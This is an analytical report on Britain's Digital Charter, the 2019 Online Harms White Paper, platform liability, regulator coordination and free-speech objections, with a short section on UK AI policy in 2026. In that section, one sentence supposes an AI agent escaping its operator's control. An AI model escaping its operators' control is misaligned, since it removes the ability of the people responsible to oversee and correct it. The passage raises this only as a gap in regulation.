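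The White Paper explained why the government would leave platforms' liability largely unchanged. It would not treat platforms as publishers because they would then have to check every post before it went up. The government thought this would be disproportionate, endanger free expression, and be hard to do on platforms that host so much content. According to evidence in the Commons committee's report, people were uploading 400 hours of video to YouTube every minute. YouTube would have needed 24,000 people watching at all times to see it all once.

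Ministers also rejected the more modest option of tightening liability for illegal content. Hosts had no reason to look for illegal posts because they were liable only for those they knew about. Stricter liability would not address material that was harmful but legal or, most importantly in the government's view, push companies to improve how they ran their services as a whole.

The argument about knowledge is weak, because the rule on knowledge was itself under review. The last argument is much better, because a duty to manage risk can cover what a platform's software recommends even when every recommended video is legal.

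Germany already had an alternative in force. Since January 2018, platforms there had faced fines of up to €50 million if they repeatedly failed to delete clearly illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint. James told the Commons committee that Britain was considering something similar, and noted that the German law was compatible with EU rules. In the law's first six months, Twitter received 264,818 complaints and acted on 28,645, or about 11%. That doesn't suggest Twitter was deleting whatever anyone complained about, though the figures don't show how many of the deleted posts were lawful. Britain could have tried tougher liability without waiting to leave the EU, but ministers chose a duty of care instead.

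### The rewrite of April 2019

DCMS published the White Paper and the rewritten charter on the same day, 8 April 2019. The main changes were these:

| | January 2018 | April 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Principles | Six | The same six |
| Values | "based on liberal values that cherish freedom, but not the freedom to harm others" | Sentence removed |
| Changes to the law | Government "may need to" make them | Government "will need to" make them |
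| Online harms | Build resilience and encourage technical solutions | Statutory duty of care with an independent regulator |
| Platform liability | A priority | Not mentioned |

The sentence on liberal values, which LSE quoted in a survey of government initiatives, was close to Hancock's own slogan. Ministers gave no reason for removing it, and the removal had no obvious effect. The change from "may" to "will" was more important because it committed the government to legislation. But the new text refers readers to the White Paper for the duty of care, so the charter was reflecting a policy that ministers had already worked out elsewhere.

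The new version also had a list of achievements, which makes it possible to check what the charter can take credit for. There are eight, and at least five of them started before January 2018:

- The social media code came from the Digital Economy Act 2017.
- The National Cyber Security Centre opened in 2016.
- Search engines and copyright owners agreed their code on pirate websites in February 2017.
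- The Data Protection Bill was already before Parliament, and Britain had to update its law for the GDPR in any case.
- The Chancellor announced money for the CDEI in the November 2017 Budget.

The other three were a security code for internet-connected devices, a review of the news industry and a review of competition in digital markets. The charter may have contributed to them, since all three appeared after it and fit its themes, but ministers might well have commissioned them anyway.

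The duty of care is harder to attribute to the charter. The Conservatives had promised a legal framework in their 2017 manifesto, Woods and Perrin had supplied the design, and Hancock himself credited the companies that stayed away. The charter gave DCMS a heading for the work and perhaps a reason to continue it. The case for crediting the charter is strongest for the review of platform liability, because May announced it in her speech on the day of the launch. That review ended without a change to the liability rules.

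### AI rules in late 2026

Britain still has no general law on AI. Existing regulators apply existing laws to it, an arrangement Hancock defended in 2017. According to his office, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for human control of AI at the Commons Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of other committees, on 30 November 2026. He wants to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to reach a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks.

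Two days later, Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that the government would seek international agreement before introducing an AI bill, although MPs and peers were pressing for stronger oversight at home. The government may not be ready to write a bill in any case. In October, Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that it was struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover. The Institute for Government has also criticised the 2026 reorganisation for dividing the AI minister's responsibilities between two departments.

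Britain legislated for social media companies without waiting for a treaty, although most of them were foreign. There is still a good argument for seeking international agreement on AI first, because foreign companies build most of the strongest models and a British law might have as much trouble reaching them as Ofcom has had with 4chan. But an agreement among G20 governments would place no duty on any company until each country wrote it into its own law. In the meantime, if an AI agent escapes its operator's control in Britain, a regulator can act only if the agent or the company has broken a law Parliament passed for another purpose.

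## Was the charter mostly a statement of aims?

The charter was mostly a statement of aims, and ministers barely disputed this. In evidence published in the House of Lords Communications Committee's *The internet* (2018), the digital minister, Margot James, said the charter's principles set out what the government wanted at "quite a high level" and would evolve with the technology. Some of her critics wanted binding rights, or a body to run the whole programme. Civil liberties groups were more worried about what would happen once ministers turned the aims into law.

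### Weak, vague or both

According to Parallel Parliament's *Data Protection Bill* (2018), Labour's deputy leader, Tom Watson, told MPs debating the bill on 5 March 2018 that the charter relied on voluntary codes that the big social media and data companies could ignore. He wanted a statutory code of rights instead, which would give people control over their own data and remedies when companies misused it, and set penalties to deter misuse.

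Hancock told Chi Onwurah in the same debate that the Bill in front of MPs already protected people's personal data. That also answers much of Watson's case. When Watson regretted on 9 May that the code had not made it into the Bill, his example was a right to see all the data an organisation holds about you. The GDPR was about to give people most of that.

Watson's better point about enforcement was that consumer groups should be able to bring cases without waiting for a particular person to complain. The GDPR let countries allow this, but the government had chosen not to. Suppose a company leaks the email addresses of two million customers. Hardly any of them has lost enough to spend an evening on a complaint, and many won't know about the leak. The regulator could still investigate on its own initiative if it noticed and had the staff, but a consumer group could complain for all of them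 at once.

Hancock had no such answer outside data protection. The Bill did nothing about bullying, for example. Watson was right about voluntary codes, and eleven weeks later Hancock himself said that self-policing had not worked, after only four of 14 companies came to his talks.

Vagueness is a separate complaint from lack of legal force, since a voluntary code can be precise. Soon after the launch, Mark Bunting, a media policy consultant and visiting associate at the Oxford Internet Institute, found the charter's details "scant". But he still preferred a voluntary approach because it was more flexible, with legislation in reserve if it failed.

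He wanted the charter to spell out how platforms should run themselves. He thought they should give users a way to appeal and publish plans for dealing with harmful content, with targets and ways of measuring progress. Anyone can check whether a company has met a published target, even if there is no penalty for missing it. He also proposed an Online Standards Forum, where government, regulators and platforms would set priorities together.

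Bunting advised most firmly against making platforms liable for what they host. A liable company has to decide what is incitement and what is political speech, and he thought this would give it even more power. He cited reports that YouTube had deleted Syrian activists' evidence of war crimes. In Germany, politicians and satirical sites had posts removed within weeks of a strict new law.

However, Hancock also suggested that platforms might keep their exemption from liability only if they had robust policies on harmful and illegal content. This is less voluntary than it sounds, because a company that let its policies lapse could lose legal protection for everything its users posted. That risk might deter it more than a fine would.

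The usual defence of the charter's vagueness was that technology changes too fast to be more definite. James told the Lords committee that anyone who regulates the internet is regulating "a moving target". Lord Gordon of Strathblane, a Labour peer, said to her that Parliament could spend a year on a Bill and find that the target had moved, or it could give ministers "Henry VIII powers" to change Acts of Parliament without passing new ones, which MPs dislike. He also said that people had "parked" many problems while they waited for the charter, so flexibility had a drawback too. James replied that a fast-moving industry should still move within the law.

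Her reply seems right, but it weakens the defence. An employer's duty to keep staff reasonably safe still applied after computers arrived because the duty is general and the guidance under it can change. The duty of care in the 2019 White Paper would have worked the same way. Fast-changing technology justifies keeping details out of an Act, but it is a poor reason to have no Act at all.

The industry was content with the charter. Julian David, chief executive of the trade association techUK, said on launch day that the sector "fully supports the objectives", according to the UK government's *Digital Charter will set new online standards for years to come*. He asked for open dialogue and for solutions that companies could deliver. Those are fair conditions, since rules can't protect people if companies are unable to follow them. But supporting the charter committed techUK's members to nothing,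 so their support is weak evidence of its quality.

### What it left out

Doteveryone, a think tank on technology and society, also welcomed the charter on launch day but asked for more. Its paper *A Democratic Digital Charter* called for a definition of internet safety that included "democracy hacking" and technology addiction, ethical standards that covered how companies design their products as well as data and AI, and investment in educating adults of all ages about the technology they use. It also warned that a "living document" could become a series of reactions to scandals.

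The charter already had a priority on disinformation, which covers part of what Doteveryone meant by democracy hacking, but it left out addiction. Baroness Kidron, a peer who campaigns for children's rights online, asked James in November 2018 whether deliberately creating compulsion was a harm. James thought the White Paper should cover it and said she would try to make sure it did. She described how a person who types "weight loss" into a video site gets bombarded with more of the same, which can make things much worse for someone already ill.

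Other people thought the charter covered too much. *A new wave of Internet censorship may be on the horizon* (Morel, 2019), written for Open Rights Group, called its remit "staggeringly broad" because it ran from bullying and copyright infringement to terrorist propaganda. Both complaints can be right, because the charter covered a very wide range of things that users might post but had little on how companies design their products. A product's design can keep a teenager on her phone at two in the morning even if she hasn't seen a single harmful post.

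### Who was in charge?

On launch day, the UK government's *Reimagining policy making for 4IR closing speech* presented the charter as the alternative to a "piecemeal response" to each problem, so it is fair to judge the charter on coordination. The House of Lords Communications Committee did so in March 2019 and was critical. In UK Parliament's *It's time to rein in big tech, says Lords committee* (2019), the committee said that over a dozen regulators had some responsibility for the digital world but none had complete oversight. It also called responses to public concern "piecemeal".

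As an example of how this can go wrong, James had told the committee that some airlines had used an algorithm to find passengers with the same surname, seat them apart and charge them extra to sit together. She believed the Competition and Markets Authority was looking into it. The committee's chairman, Lord Gilbert of Panteg, pointed out that an airline could do the same without an algorithm. So the case might belong to the competition authority, the aviation regulator or, because the airline is using personal data, the Information Commissioner. If nobody allocates the case, each regulator can reasonably leave it to the others.

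In its full report, the committee called the charter's work programme "a start" and proposed a new body, the Digital Authority. The Authority could instruct regulators to deal with specific problems. If a problem fell outside every regulator's powers, the Authority would advise the government and Parliament to create new powers. The chief executives of the main regulators would sit on its board with independent members, one of whom would chair it. It would answer to a Cabinet Office minister rather than to DCMS, and a new joint committee of both Houses would question it regularly.

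The committee also wanted ten principles to underpin all online regulation, including parity between online and offline, accountability, transparency, privacy and freedom of expression. These overlap with the charter's six, and on their own they would be just as hard to apply. When the Lords debated the report on 12 June 2019, Gilbert said the principles were "not just an aspiration" (Parallel Parliament, 2019). Policymakers and regulators would have to consider them together and balance, for example, safety against free expression, a job the charter had not given to anyone.

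Baroness Harding, a Conservative peer who had run the internet provider TalkTalk and been a trustee of Doteveryone, was blunter in the same debate. She said the charter looked to her "more like a digital work plan than a charter" (Parallel Parliament, *Regulating in a Digital World (Communications Committee Report)*, 2019). She thought it was too close to politics, because DCMS ran it informally, and too easy for powerful lobbyists to capture. The tech industry, she said, lobbied on safety and competition with one coordinated strategy, while the government dealt with the two issues separately.

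Harding's most serious objection was that DCMS had to be both "poacher and gamekeeper", because the same ministers were trying to attract investment from technology companies and to protect the public from them. She feared that lobbying would water down a code the Information Commissioner was drafting on how online services should treat children. The code took effect in 2020, though lobbying may still have weakened it. Her argument about lobbying also has a weakness, because a single Digital Authority would give lobbyists a single target. The authority would, however, be independent of the ministry that wants the investment.

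Lord Ashton of Hyde, a junior DCMS minister, replied for the government. Parallel Parliament quotes him as accepting that the charter was a work plan, saying "it is that as well". He thought the committee's ten principles were in line with the charter's six and that the White Paper satisfied them. He said the government was carefully considering the Digital Authority. Lord Stevenson of Balmacara, for Labour, said this did not advance the argument very much, and Ashton replied, "we are considering it, and we will consider it further".

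Ashton's actual reason for hesitating was that people were already suffering serious harm, and setting up a new body while coordinating the existing ones might delay the new law. That was a reasonable worry in June 2019, but Parliament took until 2023 to pass the Online Safety Act even though no Digital Authority had been created. Ashton also said that the CDEI would do some of the Authority's forward-looking work and that ministers would put the CDEI on a statutory footing, which they never did. He didn't address Harding's point about poacher and gamekeeper, though an independent regulator for online harms would answer part of it.

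In July 2020 the Competition and Markets Authority, Ofcom and the Information Commissioner's Office set up the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), as the House of Lords Library explains. The Financial Conduct Authority became a full member in April 2021. The members share research and specialist staff and work out common positions. In July 2022, for instance, Ofcom and the Competition and Markets Authority published a joint statement on how online safety and competition affect each other.

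The forum has lasted longer than the charter's own institutions. Its plan for 2026/27 includes research on consumers' attitudes to AI risks and a review of regulatory measures for managing them (DRCF, 2026). So the four regulators now talk to each other regularly, which deals with part of the committee's complaint.

The DRCF did not settle who decides when its members disagree. Ofcom might want a platform to check its users' ages thoroughly, while the Information Commissioner wants it to collect as little data about them as possible. They can agree a joint position in the forum, and usually they probably will. But the forum has no legal powers, can't direct its members, and doesn't answer directly to Parliament. In 2021 the three founding regulators acknowledged "potential limitations of a voluntary approach" and suggested that the government give them legal duties to consult and cooperate.

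In December 2021 the Lords committee called the forum a "small step in the right direction". It asked the government to turn it into a statutory Digital Regulation Board that could resolve conflicts between regulators. Ministers refused in March 2022, arguing that such a board would confuse regulators' independence and accountability, and that government and Parliament should settle conflicts between regulators' remits.

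The government had a point, because how much privacy to give up for children's safety is a political choice. But ministers then have to make such choices, and the forum cannot force them to decide. Ministers also declined to support the joint parliamentary committee, saying it would duplicate existing committees.

### What the independent review assessed

Only one outside body, the Open Government Partnership, scored anything connected with the charter, and its result is easy to misread. The partnership is an international organisation whose member governments write action plans for becoming more open, which independent researchers then assess. The UK government's *UK National Action Plan for Open Government 2019-2021* contains eight commitments. The second is to develop digital and data policy, "including the Digital Charter", in an inclusive and participatory way.

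The Open Government Partnership's *Digital Charter (UK0091)* assesses only this promise about public participation, not the charter's principles or the rest of its work programme. None of the promise's three milestones was about the charter. They covered openness at the CDEI, dialogue on a National Data Strategy, and a review of the data that government publishes.

The researchers rated the commitment's potential impact as "minor" because much of the work was already under way or planned, and the government had not explained how taking part would change what it did. They also noted that the CDEI consisted of senior professionals and had no clear strategy for reaching people without a professional interest in the subject. Open Government Partnership's *United Kingdom Design Report 2019-2021* (2021) rated none of the plan's eight commitments as transformative, and attributed the limited ambition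 largely to Brexit, which had left officials with less time.

The later finding of "substantial" completion does not contradict this. Potential impact measures how much a promise would change if the government kept it, while completion measures how much of it the government kept. For example, a minister can fully keep a promise to hold one meeting without changing much.

The CDEI ran surveys and focus groups. DCMS consulted the public on the data strategy from September to December 2020 and set up a forum that held 40 events with over 200 organisations. Open Government Partnership's *United Kingdom Transitional Results Report 2019-2021* (2022) noted that the government did not review published data because of the pandemic, and it left the "minor" rating unchanged.

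The finding is therefore some evidence about consultation on data policy, but almost none about the charter. DCMS did not revise the charter again after April 2019, so citizens had no later version to influence.

### The worry about free speech

Civil liberties groups had the opposite fear to Watson's, that the government might be too willing to act. In October 2018 Open Rights Group, Index on Censorship and Global Partners Digital issued a joint statement, which Index on Censorship published as *Adopt a ‘human rights by design’ approach towards regulating online content* (2018). They complained that recent proposals had focused almost entirely on safety. The draft code of practice for social media companies did not mention freedom of expression, even though the charter's first principle was a free and open internet.

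The three groups wrote to Hancock's successor, Jeremy Wright, in March 2019, a month before the White Paper. In the letter, published by Index on Censorship (2019), they argued that a duty of care or a binding code would encourage companies to remove lawful posts as a precaution. They wanted ministers to try other measures first, such as teaching digital skills, and to produce better evidence of harm.

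Open Rights Group also used the principle of online-offline parity against the government. Its *UK Internet Regulation Part I* reports tests of websites that internet providers were blocking under court orders against copyright infringement. In May 2018, 409 of about 1,075 blocked domains, or 38%, no longer had any legal reason to be blocked. This did less damage to free speech than the percentage suggests, because nearly all of the 409 were dead, for sale or used for abuses such as click fraud, and only three or four were found in legitimate use. But the errors show that nobody was checking the lists properly, even where a court had approved the blocking.

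The group's more worrying evidence was that law enforcement bodies were getting more than 16,000 .uk domains suspended a year by sending notices to Nominet, which runs the .uk registry. An owner who objected had to appeal to the agency that had asked for the suspension. Few people would think it fair if the police could close a bookshop by writing to its landlord, and the bookseller could appeal only to the police. Jim Killock of Open Rights Group said that the same rules online must include "the right to a fair decision".

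Open Rights Group thought the White Paper would make this worse. Its *ORG Regulation Report II* described the plan as a "privatisation of justice" because companies would decide what to remove, including legal material, without any legal process. Ashton answered in June 2019 that the rules would not cover journalistic content, which protects newspapers but not a private citizen whose post is removed. Ministers conceded part of the argument in 2022, when they dropped the duties on content that is legal but harmful to adults.

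Watson and the civil liberties groups disagreed about how much the law should do, but a good appeals process would help both. If a company had to tell a user why it removed her post and let her challenge the decision, she would have the enforceable right against a big platform that Watson wanted, and some protection for lawful speech. Appeals would not settle disputes over safety rules that restrict what people can reach in the first place. In May 2026, for example, Open Rights Group and Index on Censorship joined Mozilla and others in opposing proposed age checks and limits on access, according to ISPreview's *Tech and Civil Society Groups Warn Against Blanket UK Internet Restrictions* (2026).
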